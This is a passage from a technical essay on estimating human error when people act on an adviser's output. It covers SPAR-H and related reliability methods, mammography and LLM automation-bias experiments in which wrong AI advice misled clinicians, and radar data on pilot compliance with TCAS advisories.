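If three or more factors are worse than normal, multiplying the nominal probability by them can give a result above 1, so SPAR-H instead uses N × C ÷ [N × (C − 1) + 1], where N is the nominal probability and C is the product of the factors. Adding high stress to the poor display doubles C from 50 to 100, and the corrected chance of misunderstanding is 0.01 × 100 ÷ 1.99, or just over 50%. The estimate was already 50% without high stress, and it hardly changes because the correction applies only from the third bad factor onwards.

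The next adjustment is for dependence. Suppose a colleague checks the operator's reading of the message and would misunderstand it 5% of the time if working alone. If the operator has already misread it, the colleague is more likely to do so too, especially if they belong to the same crew, sit in the same place and see the same screen. THERP and SPAR-H offer five levels of dependence for adjusting the colleague's own error probability, P.

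| Dependence | Chance that the colleague also errs | With P = 5% | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19P) ÷ 20 | 9.75% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) ÷ 7 | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + P) ÷ 2 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

These formulas account for dependence, as the covariance does in the probability models, but the analyst chooses the level by judgement instead of measuring it. With high dependence, the second person only halves the error rate. The formulas also set a minimum chance that the second person repeats the first person's mistake. With low dependence, that minimum is 5%, even if the second person alone would almost never err.

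With every factor rated normal, SPAR-H estimates that the person fails after correct advice 1.1% of the time (0.01 + 0.001), which exceeds the limit in the invented budget even if the adviser is perfect. If the analyst rates the diagnosis as "obvious", the probability of a diagnosis error falls to 0.001, the total falls to 0.002, and the budget balances exactly. A single worksheet rating therefore determines whether the design is acceptable. The basis for the multipliers is also not easy to check. Boring and Blackman (2007) noted in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* that the method's own documents did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from.

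### IDHEAS

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS, starts from what goes on in the operator's mind. It distinguishes five functions: detecting information, making sense of it, deciding, acting, and working as a team. The general version has 71 modules for cognitive functions and 20 types of factor that influence performance, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

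IDHEAS-ECA, a version for assessing particular events, calculates two probabilities. P_t is the chance that the crew runs out of time, and P_c is the chance that one of the functions fails even with enough time. The human error probability is then 1 − (1 − P_t)(1 − P_c). If P_t is 2% and P_c is 1%, the result is just under 3%. A designer can use the two probabilities to see whether a clearer message would help or whether the alert comes too late.

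The separate functions also suit an AI adviser better than SPAR-H's single figure for diagnosis, because an operator may overlook a recommendation, misunderstand it, or understand it and reject it. A louder alert might fix the first problem but would do little for the other two. However, a finer breakdown needs more data, and Xiao and colleagues found few studies that link measured performance to human reliability through the mechanisms involved.

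### Testing the predictions on simulator crews

In the 1980s, the Electric Power Research Institute, the US electricity industry's research body, ran simulator experiments with crews from six nuclear plants. The experiments covered 117 kinds of interaction and produced more than 1,000 data points. The results supported a strong link between the time available and the chance that a crew fails to respond in time, but did not support the effects the researchers had expected from the other factors.

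The resulting method, HCR/ORE, suits urgent responses to alarms. If T is the time available to decide and T½ is the time by which half of crews have responded, then

P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ[ln(T ÷ T½) ÷ σ]

where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a value and σ measures how widely response times vary. Suppose half of crews respond within two minutes and six minutes are available. For an alarm that calls for an immediate response at a boiling-water reactor, the average σ is 0.70, and about 6% of crews respond too late. But the published bounds for σ run from 0.40 to 1.00, which gives anything from 0.3% to 14%. The formula also leaves out crews who respond promptly but do the wrong thing, so it can't provide a rate of misreading by itself.

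The main international test of the methods ran at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway between 2006 and 2010. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with easier and harder versions of simulated accidents, including a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater. Teams of analysts used different methods to predict the crews' performance on the same tasks, without seeing the results. Their error probabilities for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more. In a follow-up study in the United States, several teams used the same method, and their results also differed widely. Xiao and colleagues list inconsistent expert judgement and too little validation against simulator data among the weaknesses of the older methods, including THERP and SPAR-H.

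A study of fourteen crews can show which tasks are hard, but it can't confirm that an error probability is small. If none of the crews fails, the true rate could still be as high as 19% at the usual 95% confidence level. Confirming a rate below 0.2% would take about 1,500 trials without an error. Boring (2014), in *Human Reliability Analysis for Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, accepts that studies with licensed operators yield limited data and suggests adding simpler simulations with unlicensed participants. This would provide more trials, but novices may misread things that professionals don't.

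Underestimating the failure rate tenfold matters much more than overestimating it tenfold. In the invented budget, if people fail after correct advice 0.02% of the time instead of 0.2%, total harm falls from 10 to about 8 events per 100,000 hours. If they fail 2% of the time, it rises to about 28. A designer should check whether the budget still holds at the high end of the range. If it doesn't, the design relies on the actual rate being lower, which nobody has measured.

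### Gauges, confidence scores and free text

Analysts developed these methods for control rooms full of gauges, switches and printed procedures. Boring points out that none of the methods commonly used in the US nuclear industry was designed specifically for digital interfaces. THERP's table for checking a display has seven entries for analogue meters and one for digital indicators of the kind plants had in 1983. In Boring's view, applying such tables to modern screens clearly departs from their intended use.

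Replacing paper with a screen can change the kinds of errors that occur as well as how often they occur. Boring gives the example of computerised procedures, which can check that the operator has completed each step and so make skipped steps less likely. But the software can fail, and operators may become less vigilant while it acts automatically. A table of error rates for paper procedures doesn't include either of these problems.

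Boring's distinction between internal and external factors helps to decide which factors might carry over. High workload or stress probably affects people in much the same way whatever equipment they use, but the effect of a display depends on the particular display. In the pump example, an analyst could therefore defend the stress multiplier more easily than the screen multiplier, even though the screen multiplier mattered far more. A 2014 review of SPAR-H for computerised control rooms in the petroleum industry likewise concluded that the method's display factor needed new assumptions and weights.

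Confidence scores are even harder to account for, because a person can read the number correctly and still misunderstand what it measures. A doctor who sees "80" beside a marked area on a mammogram may take it to mean an 80% chance of cancer, when the developer meant only that the area looks more suspicious than 80% of others. A table of errors in reading numbers would not include this mistake.

For free-text explanations, the nearest published figures probably come from another method of the Electric Power Research Institute, the cause-based decision tree. It has a set of questions for each of eight ways to fail, one of which is misinterpreting a written instruction. The probability of this error is negligible if the wording is clear and complete, 3% if it is either unclear or incomplete, and 6% if it is both. Training on that particular step cuts these figures to a tenth. A step that contains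 "not", "and" and "or" adds a further error probability of 1.6% if the crew has practised it and 4.9% if it hasn't.

An AI system that writes a new explanation each time may word the same advice differently, so users can't train on the exact wording. If the 3% to 6% figures for people without training applied, the misreading rate would be 15 to 30 times the 0.2% allowed in the hypothetical budget. These figures are only a rough guide, because writers can revise an unclear step in a procedure before anyone uses it, and users can often ask an AI system what it meant. Still, they give no reason to assume that people won't misread an explanation in plain English.

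In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) examined research on autonomous ships supervised from shore. They found that unsafe operator actions cluster in handovers and emergencies, and they proposed adjusting what the system explains, and when, to the operator's current state. An error rate measured on a quiet shift could therefore be far too low for the moments when a warning matters.

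### Misreading and being misled

Unlike most methods, the cause-based decision tree gives separate figures for misread and misleading information. The highest error probability for misreading is 0.7%, which applies when an indicator is hard to find and badly designed and the control room has no formal rules for passing on readings. Information counts as misleading if the indications differ from what the procedure describes. The error probability is then 0.3% if the procedure warns of the difference, 1% if the crew has trained for that situation and 10% if it has only had general training. Without any of these, the error probability is 100%.

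The gap between 0.7% and 100% shows why a budget needs separate failure rates for correct output (h_r) and wrong output (h_w). The two are easy to confuse in SPAR-H, because its display factor applies a multiplier of 50 to "missing or misleading" displays. An analyst who uses that multiplier to estimate h_r includes some of the adviser's own errors, which the budget then counts twice. To estimate h_r, the analyst should rate the display as it appears when the adviser's output is correct.

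*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) sorts failures by direction. In a machine-to-human failure, something goes wrong with what the system passes to the person. In a human-to-machine failure, the person uses the system in a way the designer didn't intend, such as ignoring it or accepting its output without understanding it.

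Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. A recommendation may change too often, take too long to understand, or make no sense to the controller. After several incomprehensible recommendations, one controller may stop reading them, which counts as disuse in the scheme, while another may follow them anyway, which counts as misuse. Larwood and colleagues then trace the failure to possible causes, such as unusual input data or a system that reacts strongly to small changes in its input.

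The scheme helps designers find failures early in a design, but it gives no probabilities, and its categories differ from those of an error budget. For example, a correct but incomprehensible landing sequence is a machine-to-human failure in the scheme, but it counts towards h_r in the budget because the output was right and the person couldn't use it. Designers can therefore use the budget to see how much harm follows correct advice and the scheme to find which part of the system to change.

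### What incident records leave out

In principle, an investigator can classify an event by asking whether the output was right and whether the person did what it called for.

| | Person did what the output called for | Person did something else |
|---|---|---|
| Output right | No error | Misread it, rejected it or failed to carry it out |
| Output wrong | Misled | Noticed the error, or made another one |

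To fill in the table, the investigator needs a record of what the system displayed, evidence of the true situation at that moment, and some idea of what the person understood. Many records contain only the action and its result. If a pilot descends after an advisory to climb, the recorder may show the descent but not whether the pilot misheard the advisory or chose to ignore it.

Even a full record may not settle whether someone misread correct advice, because people can disagree about what an output meant. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control-room light showed whether the plant had sent a relief valve the command to close. The valve had stuck open, but the light went out, and the operators thought the valve was closed. The light was right about the command, so the operators misread it, but anyone who thinks a valve indicator should show the valve's position would say that it misled them.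 Crews often followed the TCAS advisory "Adjust vertical speed" in the wrong direction, and people could similarly disagree about whether the crews misread it or its wording misled them.

Incident databases tend to list several causes for each event. According to the NRC's course, 40 special inspection teams at US nuclear plants cited problems with procedures in 65% of cases, system design in 58%, the fit between people and equipment in 40% and individual issues in 38%. Across all ten categories, the shares add up to 420%, or about four causes per case. An engineer can't calculate a rate of misreading from such figures, because a confusing display might appear under any of those four headings.

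Broad statements about human error help even less. Xiao and colleagues cite estimates that human failure causes between 50% and 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, and warn that the label tends to hide the underlying causes. That percentage could include both crews that followed a wrong warning and crews that misread a correct one. It also leaves out how many correct outputs people read correctly, which is needed to calculate an error rate per demand.

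Sorting errors also distort the budget. In the invented example, 6 harmful events per 100,000 hours follow misleading output and 2 follow correct output. If investigators wrongly attribute 3 of those 6 to misreading, the estimate of h_r rises from 0.2% to about 0.5%, and the harm attributed to the adviser halves. The designer might then pay for more training when a better detector would have prevented more harm.

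## Experiments with wrong advice and false alerts

In an experiment, unlike in most incident records, researchers know whether each piece of advice was right and can see what the person did next. This lets them measure the two failure rates in the sequential model, h_r for people who receive right output and h_w for people who receive wrong output or silence. If people also judge the same cases without the adviser, researchers can estimate how many of the failures the advice caused.

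### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Much of the early evidence comes from a British clinical trial of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software missed only about 16 cancers in the trial, too few for a good estimate of h_w. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked 11 only in the wrong place, and left 9 unmarked.

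Twenty readers from the trial judged the new set of films with the computer's marks and called back only 52% of the patients with cancer. The software could have misled the readers, or the cases could have been unusually hard, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without marks.

| Cancers | Called back with marks | Called back without marks |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |
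| 10 marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 left unmarked | 21% | 46% |

Six experienced readers then re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was. From their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. Excluding those six cancers, readers with the marks called back 61% of the cancers, and readers without the marks called back 73%. For the unmarked cancers, the figures were 33% and 54%. Both differences were statistically significant.

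The researchers planned the second experiment only after seeing the results of the first, so the two groups were different people who could not be assigned at random. Readers with the marks also did 9 percentage points worse on the correctly marked cancers and called back slightly fewer healthy patients. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both would fit a group that was more reluctant to call anyone back. If that reluctance explained the 9 points and applied equally to every cancer, the missing marks would explain about 12 points of the 21-point difference on unmarked cancers.

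Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark may affect how readers judge abnormalities, as well as making them search less closely. Readers may notice an abnormality, doubt whether it matters and take the missing mark as reassurance. The software's makers intended it to help readers find abnormalities, not decide whether they matter. Telling readers to search more carefully would not prevent them from using it to make that decision.

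### Help for some readers and harm for others

In the original trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms, 60 of them from patients with cancer, both with and without the computer's marks. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy patients they called back. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for opposite effects that could have cancelled out in the average.

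The researchers rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the marks. They scored each reader's ability as the share of cancer patients the reader called back minus the share of healthy patients the reader called back. A reader who calls back everyone scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

With the software's marks, the 44 less able readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or roughly 32 more correct decisions in almost 2,000. The six most able readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 more misses in 90. The software had correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones.

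This analysis was exploratory. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects changed, which makes a striking contrast easier to find. Readers who rank highest in one session also tend to do a little worse in the next by chance alone. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), an earlier analysis of the trial, reduced this chance effect by rating the readers on both sessions together. It still found that the best 10% to 20% of readers made more errors on some moderately difficult cancers when they used the software, even though the software had marked those cancers correctly.

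Six readers are too few to settle who should use such software. But the two analyses give good reason to doubt that people are ignoring an adviser when it has no effect on average.

### Newer imaging systems and language models

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger differences between right and wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

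| Radiologists | Graded correctly after right advice | Graded correctly after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's advice was wrong. But the experiment had no comparison without AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes, so it can't show how many of these errors they would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated system.

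In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a real AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

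On 14 healthy cases that the AI had falsely flagged as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% of patients with the AI, compared with 21% when working alone. The AI round always came second, so a general reluctance to call patients back in that round could have produced both changes. In a separate experiment in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

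Written advice can also mislead doctors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations had no errors, while the other's had deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and their first-choice diagnosis was right 18.3 percentage points less often.

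These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because one group had wrong advice on only three cases and both had right advice on the other three. If the groups did equally well on the cases where both had right advice, the gap on the three cases with errors was about 37 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was presumably larger. But because the comparison group had right advice on every case, the gap corresponds to the importance index, not to the harm compared with working alone.

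AI advice can still help on average. In an eye-tracking study reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. An error budget needs both the average result and separate results for right and wrong advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually useful data because the AI's errors were real mistakes, not ones planted by the researchers. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer, with passages from its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts let readers calculate how often the doctors were wrong before and after the advice.

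| | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong before the advice | 171 (27%) | 44 (48%) |
| Doctor wrong after the advice | 67 (10%) | 61 (66%) |

For this adviser and these questions, h_r was therefore about 10% and h_w about 66%. Before seeing the advice, the doctors had been wrong on 48% of the questions the AI got wrong, so the advice accounts for only about 18 of the 66 percentage points.

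The measured h_w of 66% is more than twice the 30% assumed in the invented error budget. Exam questions about skin disease are poor evidence about pilots and alarms, but the gap shows how far an assumed value can be from a measured one.

### How to count automation bias

Studies report very different rates of automation bias, partly because they use different denominators. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first without AI advice and then with it. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, which the paper reports as a rate of about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where wrong advice could not have overturned a right answer, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

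In the skin disease experiment, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. But the AI contradicted a right answer only 48 times, and doctors gave up their answer in 17 of those cases, or 35%. The 3% depends heavily on how often this AI was wrong, so the 35% is a better guide to what might happen with an AI that has a different error rate, if people trust it about as much.

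Another method is to count every answer that matches the wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* scores trainee radiologists this way. The count includes errors the trainees would have made without help, so researchers need a comparison with unaided answers to tell how many the AI caused.

An error rate also doesn't measure how large the errors are. In the tissue experiment, the 7% rate hardly changed when the experts worked under time pressure, but their estimates moved further from the true value when they followed wrong advice. The size of the error matters when a pilot follows a wrong height or speed, whereas for a medicine with a strict cut-off, it may matter only which side of the cut-off the estimate falls on.

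### Missed alerts, false alerts and the 70% estimate

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of earlier experiments and estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time does not help its users. This is a good reason not to give people a poor adviser and expect them to correct it. But a single percentage can't serve as a limit for an alerting system, because if a hazard occurs in one of 1,000 situations, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.9% of the time.

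The break-even point also depends on how people use the aid. If m is the chance that the advice is wrong, the aid helps on average when

(1 − m) × benefit of right advice > m × harm from wrong advice

In the skin disease experiment, correct advice lowered the doctors' error rate by 16 percentage points and wrong advice raised it by 18. If those effects stayed the same, the AI would reduce doctors' errors overall whenever it was right more than about 53% of the time. But doctors would presumably stop trusting the AI before its accuracy fell that low, which would change both effects.

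People can also do worse with an aid whose reliability is well above 70%. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, describe an experiment in which people identified objects in road scenes under time pressure. In one version, the AI marked objects first and the person checked them. In the other, the person judged first and reconsidered if the AI disagreed.

| Time limit | Wrong when working alone | Wrong with the AI first | Wrong with the person first |
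|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 15% | 22% | 32% |
| 8 seconds | 15% | 19% | 28% |
| 10 seconds | 38% | 18% | 30% |

The AI scored 88.7% on a standard measure of object detection, which is not directly comparable with the share of objects a person gets right. People still did better alone at both shorter time limits. Strangely, people working alone made more than twice as many errors when they had more time, so these early results need to be replicated before a designer relies on them.

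A single reliability figure also does not show whether the aid misses hazards or raises false alarms. Alberdi and colleagues (2008) separated the two by following individual areas of the mammograms from the British trial. Their analysis covers 2,889 reports on 59 cancers, but the detailed comparison includes only the 45 that at least one reader had missed. The table shows how the readers' judgements changed when they used the software.

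| Area of the mammogram | Change in share noted by readers | Change in share judged suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer with a correct mark | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Cancer without a correct mark | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| Harmless area with a false mark | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |

The software helped readers notice cancers it marked but made them less likely to notice those it missed. Across all cancer areas, these effects nearly cancelled out. False marks drew readers' attention to many harmless areas, some of which they judged suspicious.

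The analysis also found a problem with counting only whether a reader calls a patient back. In about 13.5% of the callbacks, the reader had picked out a harmless area and missed the cancer, but the trial still counted the decision as correct. This happened 196 times with the software and 196 times without it, so it doesn't explain the effects of the marks.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* tested how missed abnormalities and false alerts from AI affected radiologists reading chest X-rays. Without AI, the radiologists had a false-negative rate of 2.7%. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, the rate rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the experimental condition. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, their false-positive rate rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. Each radiologist worked under all the conditions, so differences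 between radiologists cannot explain the results.

This seems to conflict with the British eye-tracking experiment, in which readers wrongly called back fewer patients when the AI raised a false suspicion. Besides the effect of the order, the researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false marks. These readers may have found that easier because they could see the marked area and judge it for themselves. Rejecting false marks can still take time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the same experiment, gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, though harder images may explain some of the difference.

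### Testing the remedies

Developers can try to reduce these errors by changing when people see the advice, what accompanies it, or how people prepare to use it. In a 2026 experiment, Orson Xu and colleagues tested the order of advice with nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, who diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. People deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. Among doctors, the effect was particularly strong when the AI's answer came with an explanation.

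Less deference can mean more errors if the AI is usually right. In the road-scene experiment, people made fewer errors at every time limit when the AI went first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses, whether as a first or a second opinion. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is also only a partial defence against wrong advice. All the doctors in the skin disease experiment did this, and they still abandoned about a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

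According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested showing users how probable each AI output is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a related idea with 72 doctors who had received training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The ratings were calculated by averaging the output of three language models from different families.

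The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but errors were probably easier for the traffic light to flag in the trial than they would be in service. The researchers had put the errors into the recommendations, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Real models often share errors, as Shi and colleagues found, and a wrong answer could then get a green light. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped.

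Explanations can make people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. In Xu's experiment, a plain-language explanation from the AI improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, such advice would help laypeople on average only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time. Doctors' accuracy stayed about the same when the AI explained a wrong answer convincingly. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

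Pictures that show which parts of an image influenced an AI may not protect doctors from wrong advice either. Jabbour and colleagues gave 572 clinicians nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute breathing problems, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Advice from a systematically biased AI made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium*.

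In the skin disease experiment, citations seem to have partly discouraged doctors from checking the AI's answers, although they are meant to make checking easier. The doctors rated whether each cited passage supported the AI's answer. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they accepted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 decisions if they thought a source supported the AI's answer, and in 23 of 25 otherwise.

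Chanda and colleagues caution that these groups are small and that their study did not experimentally vary the quality of the sources. The doctors rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to think the passages supported it. A better test would attach supporting, irrelevant and contradictory passages to both right and wrong answers, and include answers with no sources.

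The evidence on training is less direct. All the doctors in the Pakistan trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and many still followed wrong advice. In the British mammogram trial, readers saw examples where the software often placed inappropriate marks, and their instructors told them to examine the films before looking at its output. Twenty of these readers later took part in the 2004 experiment, where they missed most of the unmarked cancers.

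Neither study compared trained people with untrained ones, so training may have reduced the errors without eliminating them. The content of the training also matters, because examples of false marks teach a reader to question the software's marks but not necessarily to look for hazards it failed to mark. To test training on failures properly, researchers would have to assign it at random and measure people's responses to both missed hazards and false alerts.

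### The planted-error problem

If an adviser is wrong in 2% of cases, researchers need about 5,000 cases to observe 100 errors. Even then, a measured h_w of 30% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 39%. With such an adviser, each of the 46 doctors in the skin disease experiment would have had to answer about 100 questions instead of 16 to see the same number of errors. Most researchers therefore select cases that the adviser got wrong, or write wrong advice themselves.

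| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, 2004 | 20 of 30 cancers (67%) | Real misses, selected by the researchers |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 cases (30%) | Planted in a simulated system |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 cases (47%) | Real errors, selected by the researchers |
| Pakistan trial | 3 of 6 cases (50%) | Planted in ChatGPT's advice |
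| Traffic-light trial | 3 of 6 cases (50%) | Planted in ChatGPT's advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 decisions (12.5%) | Real errors, not selected for being wrong |

People who notice so many errors may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would in ordinary work. The experiment would then underestimate h_w. Alberdi and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2004 by making the new set look like those in the original trial. They kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to its earlier range, even though the software now missed far more cancers. They also did not tell readers that the software's sensitivity was lower.

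The disguise seems to have worked at least partly. Of the 20 readers, ten returned a questionnaire afterwards; four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks were more useful. But the readers' expectations came from an earlier set in which the software had done much better. Their behaviour may be a fair guide to how people respond when a trusted adviser suddenly gets worse, but not to how they respond once they have learned its new error rate.

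Trust may also grow over months of use, which a short experiment cannot reproduce. Radiologists in the Dratsch experiment saw 10 right suggestions before the first wrong one could appear. With an adviser that is wrong 2% of the time, people see about 49 right outputs for every wrong one. Over months they may come to check it less, which would make h_w higher in routine use than in the laboratory. Evidence from routine care is needed to test this.

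The source of the errors matters as well as their number. An adviser's real errors are the right ones for estimating h_w, but they tend to occur on difficult cases, where people often fail without help. Researchers therefore need to compare the results with unaided performance to separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the cases. Errors planted by researchers can go into ordinary cases, which makes the effect of the advice easier to isolate. But planted errors may be more obvious or more convincing than real ones, and they may not fall on the cases the adviser would get wrong.

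Results from the same mammogram software show how much the setting can matter. In the original trial, readers judged cancer areas suspicious 3.7 percentage points less often when the software failed to mark those areas correctly. In the 2004 experiment, readers using the software called back patients with unmarked cancers 25 percentage points less often than the unaided group did. The first figure concerns areas and the second patients, and the cases and comparison groups also differed, so the selected errors can't account for the whole gap. Still, a designer who had only one of these figures could judge the risk very differently from a designer who had only the other.

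The high proportion of cancers in most test sets may also affect the results. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher on visual search, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more as the disease becomes rarer. Both h_r and h_w could therefore be higher in the clinic than in the experiment.

Instead of relying on a measured h_w, a designer can assume that people always fail when the adviser does. h_w would then be 100%, and the adviser in the invented budget could be wrong on no more than about one hazard in 166. This requirement is roughly three times as strict as the original one in 50, but it would hold however much people came to trust the adviser, as long as they continued to use its correct output equally well.

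## Service records and accident investigations

Service records show how people treat an adviser in ordinary work, and they may cover millions of flight hours or tens of thousands of patients. But researchers usually have to infer what the person understood, and sometimes whether the adviser was right. Accident investigations give a much fuller account, but only of single events that ended badly.

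### How often pilots follow TCAS

When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder can send the details to radar stations on the ground. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used these messages to study a year of flying in the busiest part of European airspace. It found 1,256 initial advisories in more than 9 million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. It excluded advisories that lasted less than 8 seconds and a type whose required vertical speed is missing from the messages, which left 1,032.

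The pilots' responses were judged in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with fixed thresholds from industry guidance. Method B tests whether the vertical speed has changed by then as much as it would have with ICAO's standard pilot.

| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
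| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The two methods' results differ most when TCAS issues an advisory to level off. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the advisory comes, a pilot who responds exactly as the standard requires will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after 8 seconds, and Method A may count this as flying the wrong way. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A probably overcounts opposite responses, but say data recorded on board are needed to settle the question. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add Method B indicators to its shared flight data programme in 2025.

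Under both methods, pilots did worst on TCAS advisories to climb or descend. Under Method B, they followed 31% of these 270 advisories, responded too weakly to 39% and did not respond to 23%. Of the 38 aircraft in level flight at the time, 24 showed no response. Of the 85 aircraft that followed the advisory, 58 were already moving in the required direction, so their pilots had less to change.

By Method A, crews followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories above 29,000 feet. This is evidence against the common explanation that pilots ignore an advisory because they can see the other aircraft, which is easier at low altitude. Pilots also report better compliance than the radar data show. In a 2017 survey, they put the share of advisories that crews don't follow at about 11%. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the results, points to gaps in training, with pilots practising the less common advisories,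 such as those that make them cross the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

The estimated risk depends heavily on the choice of method. In the earlier calculation for TCAS logic that just meets ICAO's limit of 0.18, the overall risk ratio rose to 0.344 when one pilot in five ignored the advisory. The ratio is about 0.69 if only Method A's 38% count as following the advisory, and about 0.26 if everyone does except the 10% who, by Method B, did nothing or went the wrong way. The true ratio could lie outside this range, because a weak response may be enough to avoid a collision and a pilot who ignores TCAS may avoid the other aircraft by sight.

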